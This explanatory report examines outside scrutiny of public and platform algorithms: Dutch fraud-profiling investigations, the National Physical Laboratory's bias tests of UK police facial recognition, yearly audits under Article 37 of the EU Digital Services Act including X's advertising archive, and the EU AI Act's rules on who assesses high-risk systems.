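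### What each body could compel, see and publish

The bodies with the strongest legal powers did not always see the most.

| Body | How it got evidence | What it saw | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague District Court | Both sides submitted it; the judges could hold gaps against the state | The SyRI legislation and the state's description, but not the model | A full judgment |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Legal right to government records | Documents, controls and staff at nine organisations | Named organisations and their failures |
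| PwC and Algorithm Audit | The auditees chose to cooperate | DUO's files and data; for Algorithm Audit, also totals by origin | Full reports, which the minister sent to parliament |
| Lighthouse Reports and WIRED | Freedom-of-information requests and the prospect of a lawsuit | Rotterdam's code and trained model | The findings and a description of the method |
| Amsterdam | It owned the system | Everything, including results on live applications | Its experience, through reporters |

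The commissioned researchers depended most on voluntary cooperation. Algorithm Audit could not tell whether it had received every relevant document, and DUO said that some no longer existed after 13 years. The researchers still produced the only measurements of what happened to real people at each step, because DUO and the statistics office agreed to supply data. They had no power to change anything, but the government, under political pressure, acted on their findings within weeks.

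A system can also fall outside the rules because of how the law defines AI. EU law will require many public bodies to assess how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights, but Amnesty International notes that it is unclear whether a simple scoring rule like DUO's counts as AI.

### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

The state's argument for SyRI's secrecy has some force. One of the few indicators the state revealed was a bank balance that grows very fast within a year. Someone with undeclared savings who knew this could spread the deposits over several years or accounts. The judges did not dismiss this concern, but answered that a state that hides its model needs some other way to show that the model is sound.

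DUO's experience suggests that disclosing criteria can be less dangerous than officials fear. Its three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments, yet DUO still found misuse in 35.3% of its checks in 2019. This is only one case, and few students read parliamentary papers. Students also cannot change their age, and they would need another false address to register further from their parents. Secrecy is easier to justify for indicators that people can easily alter, such as the timing of a bank transfer.

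The same history is a problem for advocates of disclosure, because publishing the criteria could not reveal the disparity. That required figures on the origins of the students whom DUO selected. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had used the published criteria to warn DUO of possible bias. Amnesty International disputes this, writing that DUO employees and lawyers raised concerns that DUO failed to investigate properly. Even on that account, more than ten years passed before anyone measured the effect. In 2019 DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly and correctly concluded that the profile did not use origin, but it does not appear to have considered indirect discrimination.

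A government could publish selection rates and error rates for each group without helping fraudsters much, while keeping its cut-offs and most sensitive indicators confidential. An outside auditor could inspect those in private, as the Netherlands Court of Audit can do with police systems. The Court also holds that citizens must be able to understand how the government uses algorithms and know where to object, which requires telling people that a profile helped to select them.

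## Laboratory tests of police facial recognition in Britain

The Dutch investigators struggled to measure discrimination because DUO did not record students' origins. Discrimination is easier to measure in facial recognition because testers can recruit volunteers who state their own ethnicity and whose identity they know. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has tested police software this way since 2022. At some settings it found large differences between ethnic groups, including in a tool that every British police force uses. Police chiefs learned of those differences about 15 months before the public did.

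### How a face search works

The software finds the face in a picture and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face's features. It compares this template with those of stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a chosen threshold, the software reports a possible match.

POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, describes three police uses of facial recognition. In live recognition, a camera scans people in the street and compares them with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it in March 2026. In retrospective recognition, police search for an unknown face from CCTV or a phone among photographs of people they have held in custody. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and runs the search on the spot.

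A search can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

*False positive identification rate* = searches for people **not** in the database that return a match ÷ all searches for people not in the database

*False negative identification rate* = searches for people **in** the database that fail to return them ÷ all searches for people in the database

Like the cut-off for sepsis alerts, the threshold trades one error against the other. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that searches the Police National Database, gives both rates at five thresholds. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not:

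| Threshold | People found | People missed | Searches that return only wrong people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more people and adds two false matches. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 finds only eight more people and adds 299 false matches. Each product has its own scale, so 0.80 on one is not equivalent to 0.80 on another.

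The person at risk from a false match in live recognition is the passer-by whom officers stop, whereas a false match in a database search puts at risk someone whose old custody photograph resembles the face in the picture.

### The 2023 test of live recognition

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NeoFace, an NEC product that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both used. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, paid for the work. The Metropolitan Police supplied the software and a large set of custody photographs.

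The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies for film extras, with police cadets for the youngest ages. The volunteers walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. They were not on the police watchlists, but the laboratory later replayed the video against a list that included them to measure how often the software found them. To count false matches, it also replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. Each measurement used about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

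| Threshold | Volunteers found | Asian volunteers with a false match | Black volunteers with a false match | White volunteers with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

White volunteers made 45% of the walks and Black volunteers 29%. The imbalance at a threshold of 0.56 was too large to attribute to chance, and Mansfield advised police to use the default threshold of 0.60 or higher.

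The test list was much longer than any the police used, which helped to expose rare errors. A shorter list gives fewer chances for a false match, so Mansfield scaled the results down. With a list of 10,000, a threshold of 0.60 and slightly looser settings for detecting faces, the software would find 89% of the people on the list and wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000. An earlier version, with a smaller watchlist, had found about 72% and wrongly flagged one in 1,000. About 38,000 people walked towards the cameras on the busiest test day, so even the improved rate implies about six false alerts.

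Mansfield called the system equitable at a threshold of 0.60 because the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, but this does not show that the system treats groups equally. Only six volunteers in the table had a false match at that threshold, too few to rule out a real difference, and none of them was white. The software also found Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

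The same study tested NeoFace on still photographs, for retrospective and operator-initiated searches. When the person was in the database, NeoFace ranked them first every time. When the laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, 17 volunteers had wrong matches scoring 0.56 or more, and 11 of them were Black. Based on the first result, the police web page *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* said that performance in retrospective and operator-initiated searches did not vary between demographic groups, but this was true only of searches for people who were in the database.

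### The test of the national database search

The Police National Database uses different software, made by Cognitec. Police use it to run about 25,000 face searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's second test. For that test, the laboratory reused photographs of 401 of its volunteers from 2022. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not.

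With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Its errors differed sharply between groups once the laboratory applied thresholds:

| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | Share correctly found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
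| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women overall and 1.5% for men. Testing only by ethnicity would have hidden the difference between Black women and Black men. At the stricter threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of Asian people, compared with 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

The National Physical Laboratory also used arrest figures to estimate who would be wrongly matched if police searched for a typical mix of suspects. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian and Black people made up an estimated 56% of the top-ranked wrong matches but only about 18% of arrests. Their real share of wrong matches is probably lower, because the test database held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, while most people police arrest are white. The laboratory added that the choice of whom to search for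 can affect the results more than bias in the software.

### What officials knew, and when

The Home Office's own tests in 2022 found more false positives among women and uneven performance across racial groups, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, one of its ministers told Parliament in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

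Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to NPCC documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey.

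At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500 searches with a possible match. The forces may have had a real problem, but its seriousness depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which the figures do not include. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only 8% of the right people, but the volunteers' photographs were sharp and recent. Blurred CCTV images would probably score lower, so a strict threshold could discard many more genuine matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told the reporters that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights.

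The National Physical Laboratory could test independently, but its client, the Home Office, decided when anyone else saw the results. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and published an updated version on December 4, 2025, the day it opened a consultation on new legislation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

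The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters which threshold police were using, but the *Summary* suggests it was about 0.80 or lower. It puts the chance of finding someone who is in the database at over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the chance was that high only at thresholds in that range, where at least 2.7% of searches for people outside the database produced a false match.

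In response to the test, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm. In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new software to be in use during 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November 2026, offers it to forces from 2027. The announcement also describes the replacement as "without bias", whereas the earlier *Summary* had claimed only that groups did not differ significantly at some settings. NeoFace also had such settings, and its disparities appeared when the threshold was lowered.

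### What happens outside the laboratory

Both tests left out the officers who review possible matches. The Home Office relies heavily on this review, in which a trained operator and then an investigator must check each result and look for other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, NPCC documents recorded no wrongful arrests from database searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

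The police inspectorate examined these checks at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence rather than evidence, and some checked too little before acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. In a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted, and searches that used blurred pictures or pictures of several people, which were worse than the pictures that produced the laboratory's near-perfect results.

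Accurate software also cannot correct for whom officers choose to scan. Operator-initiated searches were 100% accurate for every group in Mansfield's test. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that South Wales Police ran such searches on 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, and that 24% of them were from ethnic minorities. These groups make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures. The force said they raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

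The group comparisons exclude people of mixed ethnicity. The laboratory took each volunteer's photographs within a day or two of each other, so the results do not cover matching against a picture taken ten years earlier. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 images to test a live facial recognition product from Corsight.

### The arguments for and against police use

Police argue that facial recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss, and that a human always makes the final decision. The Home Office says fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap, and that crime there fell 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the announcement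 includes no comparison with a similar area without cameras. Retrospective searches can also identify missing or dead people.

Big Brother Watch (2023) calls live facial recognition "suspicionless mass surveillance", since police check thousands of people to find a few. Better accuracy does not answer this objection, which applies equally to people the software scans correctly. Police reply that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. Campaigners also fear that cameras will keep people away from protests, which laboratory tests of error rates cannot measure. *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (Collings, 2026) reports that eight groups asked the force in August 2026 to drop its plans for live recognition.

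Another complaint, made in Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), is that the technology spread among police and private companies without a specific law to govern it.

### What courts and regulators have said

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had used live recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules did not make clear whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could place cameras. The Metropolitan Police faced a similar challenge from Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. In February 2024 the force's cameras had matched Thompson to a photograph of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

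Thompson and Carlo lost in April 2026, when the High Court held in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that the force's policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough. The policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Officers must also consider whether a deployment might deter lawful protest.

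The ruling was narrow. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its statutory equality duty. The judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool, and they refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

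The ICO audited how five forces handle the data and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police had already paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

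In November 2026 the government promised a law specific to police facial recognition, mandatory independent testing for bias, and a single watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Scotland plans to settle the legal position before its police use live facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

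In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans. But Webster said they did not explain who would judge whether a particular use works and is acceptable, or whether the watchdog would have the money and expertise to carry out audits. A year earlier, after the database findings came out, Webster had told the government that oversight depends on publishing such research promptly.

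## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the main European Union (EU) law on online services, the largest online platforms must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. This gives them less control over their audits than Britain's Home Office had over its facial recognition tests, whose release date it chose. The first reports came out in late 2024, and platforms are now publishing the third round. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the law against these companies, fined the social network X €120 million, partly for breaching a duty that X's auditor had said the company met.

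### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook, TikTok, AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties of these three services begin four months after designation, so this year's audits will not cover them.

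The auditor must check the platform against a long list of duties. Four of them concern algorithms or outside scrutiny of the platform:

- The platform must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.
- It must explain the main factors in its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, and offer a version that does not rely on profiling.
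- It must keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements, with each one available until a year after the platform last showed it.
- It must give qualified researchers access to public data.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, conduct these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The consultancy FTI Consulting explained how it met these limits in its first audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI said it had checked the whole firm for conflicts, but it confirmed the 12-month limit only for the staff it assigned to the audit.

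The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, sets detailed rules on audit methods. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that auditors must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which is the higher of the two levels of confidence used in accounting. FTI used its own definition, "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", which is hard to enforce.

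The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The platform then has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it will not. It must publish the audit within three months of completion, according to EUR-Lex's summary of the rules.

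### The spread of opinions

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG conducted 17 of the 19 audits in the 2024 round (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. In 2025, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO.

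KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 reports from the 2025 round. Temu and the adult site XNXX had not published theirs by December. Nineteen platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat a positive one with comments, and the adult site Stripchat a fully positive one. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

These results sound worse than they are, because failing a single duty is enough for a negative overall opinion. The results for each duty are more informative:

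| Duty (2025 round) | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Explain the main factors in recommendations | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Give researchers access to public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

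Auditors most often failed platforms on a duty they could check with a sample of messages and dates. They mostly offered comments on the broad duty to assess systemic risks.

KPMG, one of the auditors, describes a "steady improvement". Negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. However, these percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor judges 20 duties and fails the platform on two, the negative rate is 10%. If the next year's auditor reaches no conclusion on those two and passes the other 18, the rate falls to zero even if the platform has changed nothing.

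The 2026 round is still incomplete. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

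### How X's advertising archive passed its audit

FTI audited X between March and August 2024. Its evidence consisted of public information, written statements from X, written answers to questions, internal documents and interviews with staff. In several sections of the report, FTI used the EU template's space for audit criteria to list this evidence instead of stating what X had to do to pass.

The DSA requires platforms to offer two ways into the advertising archive: a search page and an API, which lets a researcher's own software request data in bulk. FTI found the search page's output "overly challenging for the average user" and the alternative, a downloadable file, "increasingly impractical". It found the API's instructions unclear, and its test of the API produced an error message saying that its account had no access, even though the account had every tier X offered.

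FTI nevertheless concluded that X complied with the duty to make the archive public and that the archive held all the required information, including the content of each advertisement. It suggested improving the search function and limiting how much the downloadable file retained. FTI seems to have treated the failed test as an inconvenience rather than a breach.

### How the Commission tested the same archive

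The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), whose full text the US House Judiciary Committee later posted online. Commission staff found that a user could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. Someone looking for scam advertisements across Europe would already need to know who had placed them. The results came as a spreadsheet with a link to each advertisement instead of its content. X made users wait 200 seconds for each file. When Commission staff bypassed the delay, they received accurate files in 15 seconds.

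The most damaging evidence concerned missing advertisements. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF, had collected 31,362 advertisements that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. Bouchaud then looked for two samples of them in the archive:

| Sample | Advertisements sought | Found in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 large advertisers, leaving out one whose advertisements were entirely absent | 11,045 | 5,768 (52%) |
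| Chosen at random from the whole collection | 250 | 58% |

If the first sample includes the absent advertiser, the share found falls to 47%.

This test worked because it started outside the archive. Someone who inspects only the archive cannot tell that advertisements are missing from it. An auditor could improve on the test by comparing the archive with X's own records of the advertisements it served, because the DSA entitles auditors to all relevant data. Outside researchers do not get that access.

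X replied that a bug had blocked the API and that it had fixed the bug on July 13, 2024. It also cited its positive audit and other research that it said confirmed the archive's accuracy. The European Commission answered that it need not accept an audit "at face-value" and that FTI's own failed API test pointed to a breach. It considered Bouchaud's study stronger than the other research because of its method and large sample. X intends to challenge the fine, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*.

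The Commission found two other breaches in the same decision:

| Duty | FTI's audit, 2024 | BDO's audit, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive users through design | Too few controls and no established way to find deceptive features | No conclusion | Breach: the "verified" checkmark misled users |
| Keep an advertising archive | Complies, with suggestions | No conclusion | Breach |
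| Give researchers access to public data | No finding in the summary | No conclusion | Breach: X's eligibility rules were too strict and its data limits too low |

FTI noticed a weakness that might have allowed the deceptive design breach, but its summary of that finding does not mention the checkmark. It also recorded part of the archive breach but still passed X on that requirement.

### Where auditors declined to conclude

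It is impossible to say whether auditors would have caught the problems the Commission found at Meta and TikTok. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists the duties that auditors skipped in the first round because the Commission was already investigating compliance with them. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Both left out researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made this access "burdensome" (Iyer, 2025, *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*).

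KPMG had also skipped TikTok's advertising archive. TikTok later avoided a fine over advertising transparency by making binding commitments, including a better archive, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the 2024 audit, KPMG reached no conclusion on how TikTok assessed and reduced risks such as addictive design. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital regulation essentials*. KPMG also withheld an opinion on systemic risk at AliExpress, which the Commission has since fined €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

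The auditors' reason for withholding a conclusion on a duty under investigation is that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises members to withhold a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The concern is understandable, but every audit carries the risk of missing something, and an opinion covers only the evidence available at the time. Holznagel points out that nothing in Article 37 expressly allows auditors to skip a duty under investigation, and that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully.

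FTI gave the platform X negative conclusions on systemic risk while the Commission was investigating the same subject, which shows that an auditor can judge compliance with a duty during an investigation. No other auditor gave a negative conclusion on systemic risk that year. The Commission's decision on X supports FTI's approach because the Commission treated an audit as information that does not bind it. As of December 2025, however, the Commission had not formally told auditors whether they may withhold a conclusion on a duty under investigation, according to Albert.

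Auditors disagree on how investigations should affect the overall opinion. KPMG found that BDO passed X on every duty it judged in 2025, sometimes with comments, but gave the platform a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason.

Auditors can also fail to reach a conclusion on a duty because documents are missing. Platforms must keep the documents supporting their risk assessments for three years. FTI asked X for these documents several times but never received them. It reached "no conclusion" on that duty, even though it stated in its summary that X had not preserved the documents. A platform that withholds a damaging file can therefore get a milder result than one that hands it over. FTI also reported that it could not interview some of the staff it needed and that X had redacted some of the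 evidence.

### Platforms that write their own benchmarks

Many of the DSA's duties use words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. An auditor needs definitions to judge compliance, and Holznagel found that EY used Facebook's definitions. EY copied the text of the law into its report as the audit criteria and, where available, added "management's definition". Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

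Facebook defined a "timely" answer to a complaint as one given within 72 hours. It suspended users for posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for 24 hours in the country concerned. Holznagel considers the suspension rule surprisingly lenient, but under EY's approach the auditor checks only whether Facebook follows the rule, not whether it is strict enough. This approach can also miss design defects. Campaigners complained that users had to keep choosing Facebook's option to turn off profiling because it did not stay selected. EY did not mention this as a problem.

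The YouTube audit published by Google begins with the company's own assessment of whether it complied. Accountants call this kind of audit an attestation engagement.

This arrangement has some merit. The Commission's rules tell platforms to give auditors their benchmarks, and an accounting firm has no authority to settle what an EU law means. The audits have also made the benchmarks public, so regulators and campaigners can now argue that 72 hours is too long. Holznagel replies that the rules can only refer to sharing measurements, because an auditor who adopts the platform's reading of the law is no longer assessing compliance with the law itself.

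Without common benchmarks, the same verdict can mean different things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked compliance with the duty to let users label paid promotions. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) also found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency across 19 platforms and search engines.

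The Commission's guidelines on minors partly help by stating that asking users their age is not enough, which gives an auditor something specific to test. However, the guidelines are not binding, and most of the other duties have no comparable guidance.

### Audits of process and audits of outcome

Suppose a video app recommends extreme dieting videos to teenagers. A process audit checks whether the company identified this risk, scored it, chose a precaution and kept records. In an outcome audit, auditors open test accounts posing as 14-year-olds and count how many such videos appear before and after the company introduces the precaution. The company could pass the process audit even if the number of videos stays the same.

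In the systemic-risk audits, auditors have mostly examined companies' processes. In the YouTube audit, EY inspected the company's criteria for scoring risks, but Holznagel found no sign that EY questioned them or made its own assessment. EY also inspected the recommender system's code and documentation and confirmed that the main factors matched those YouTube had published. This was a useful check on the accuracy of YouTube's disclosure, which outsiders could not have done, but it does not show what the system recommends to a depressed teenager. EY expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn.

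The auditors' caution has a legal basis. The Commission's rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they still have reasonable doubts after other checks. The DSA also sets no maximum number of harmful recommendations, so an auditor who counted them would have to choose a threshold. But the rules also require auditors to analyse whether a platform's precautions are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and they probably cannot judge whether a precaution is effective without measuring its results.

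An audit of process can still expose serious failings if the auditor reads the paperwork critically. In its assessment of illegal sales, X listed five risks and five controls but did not connect any control to a risk. It then halved its estimate of the danger without explaining why. When FTI asked how X knew whether its controls worked, X said it counted the harmful posts that users reported after its own systems had missed them. This count is a poor measure of success because it can fall when users stop reporting harmful posts as well as when there are fewer of them. FTI concluded that X could not show that its controls reduced risk.

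Albert credits FTI with being more critical than its peers but warns that even audits like FTI's can reduce social harm to a checklist of documents and controls. Scott and Jahangir note that the latest reports still do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

### When the client can change auditors

The Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act Recommendations for strengthening auditing regime* (2021) warned, before the DSA became law, that firms might give platforms favourable audits to protect their consulting work for them. It recommended that lawmakers separate auditing from consulting. The 12-month limits only partly achieve this, because they cover only services related to the audited matters. They also don't address the audit fee, which can make auditors dependent on the companies they audit. Field experiments in other industries have tested ways to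 prevent this dependence.

X's change of auditor is the clearest reason for concern. After FTI reached negative conclusions, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was still uncertain and that the Commission might disagree. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert regards this as an attempt to reset the process. X may have had other reasons, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. Still, X's next report contained no negative conclusion on systemic risk, and the law did not require X to fix the problems first.

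In 2024, every platform except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion from an auditor it was paying, and in 2025 Wikipedia received the highest share of negative conclusions. These results do not suggest that platforms can simply buy a clean report. Auditors' incentive to please the platforms that pay them may matter more for vague duties, where an auditor can defend a lenient conclusion, than for missed deadlines, which anyone can count.

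Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how the Commission and national authorities searched the first round of reports for recurring risks. The Commission has also refused a request for a platform's risk assessment, partly to protect the audit then under way, but the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced.

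## Which AI systems need an outside assessor under the EU AI Act

The yearly outside audit that large platforms face is unusual in EU law. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will let developers assess most high-risk AI systems themselves, including those used in hiring, lending and welfare. Many descriptions of the law overstate when an outside assessor, called a notified body, is required. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur writes that notified bodies "must be involved" if a system is high-risk. The testing company TÜV SÜD tells manufacturers in a press release carried by PresseBox that a notified body must verify AI "in higher risk classes".

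In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and changed how the Act treats products. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the amended text.

### What counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The system must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside assessment of the product. They cover medical devices, lifts, toys and pressure equipment, among others. Since the 2026 amendment, "safety component" no longer covers software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

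A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists eight areas:

1. Biometrics, such as face recognition and emotion recognition
2. Critical infrastructure
3. Education
4. Employment
5. Essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance
6. Law enforcement
7. Migration and border control
8. Courts and elections

A developer may declare that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates them using their personal data. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, documents its reasons and registers the system. A national authority can later overrule that decision, and must fine a developer that misclassified its system to avoid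 the rules.

Every high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Developers must test each system before release against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. These requirements are the same whether the developer or an outside body carries out the conformity assessment.

### Who carries out the assessment

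Article 43 assigns each kind of system to a procedure:

| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The developer may do so if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body must |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The developer |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |
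| Machinery, cars, aircraft and trains | Whoever the law for that product requires; most of the AI Act does not apply |

Self-assessment, which the Act calls "internal control", has three steps. The developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then checks the technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The developer is legally responsible for the declaration, but no outsider has to examine the system before the developer signs it.

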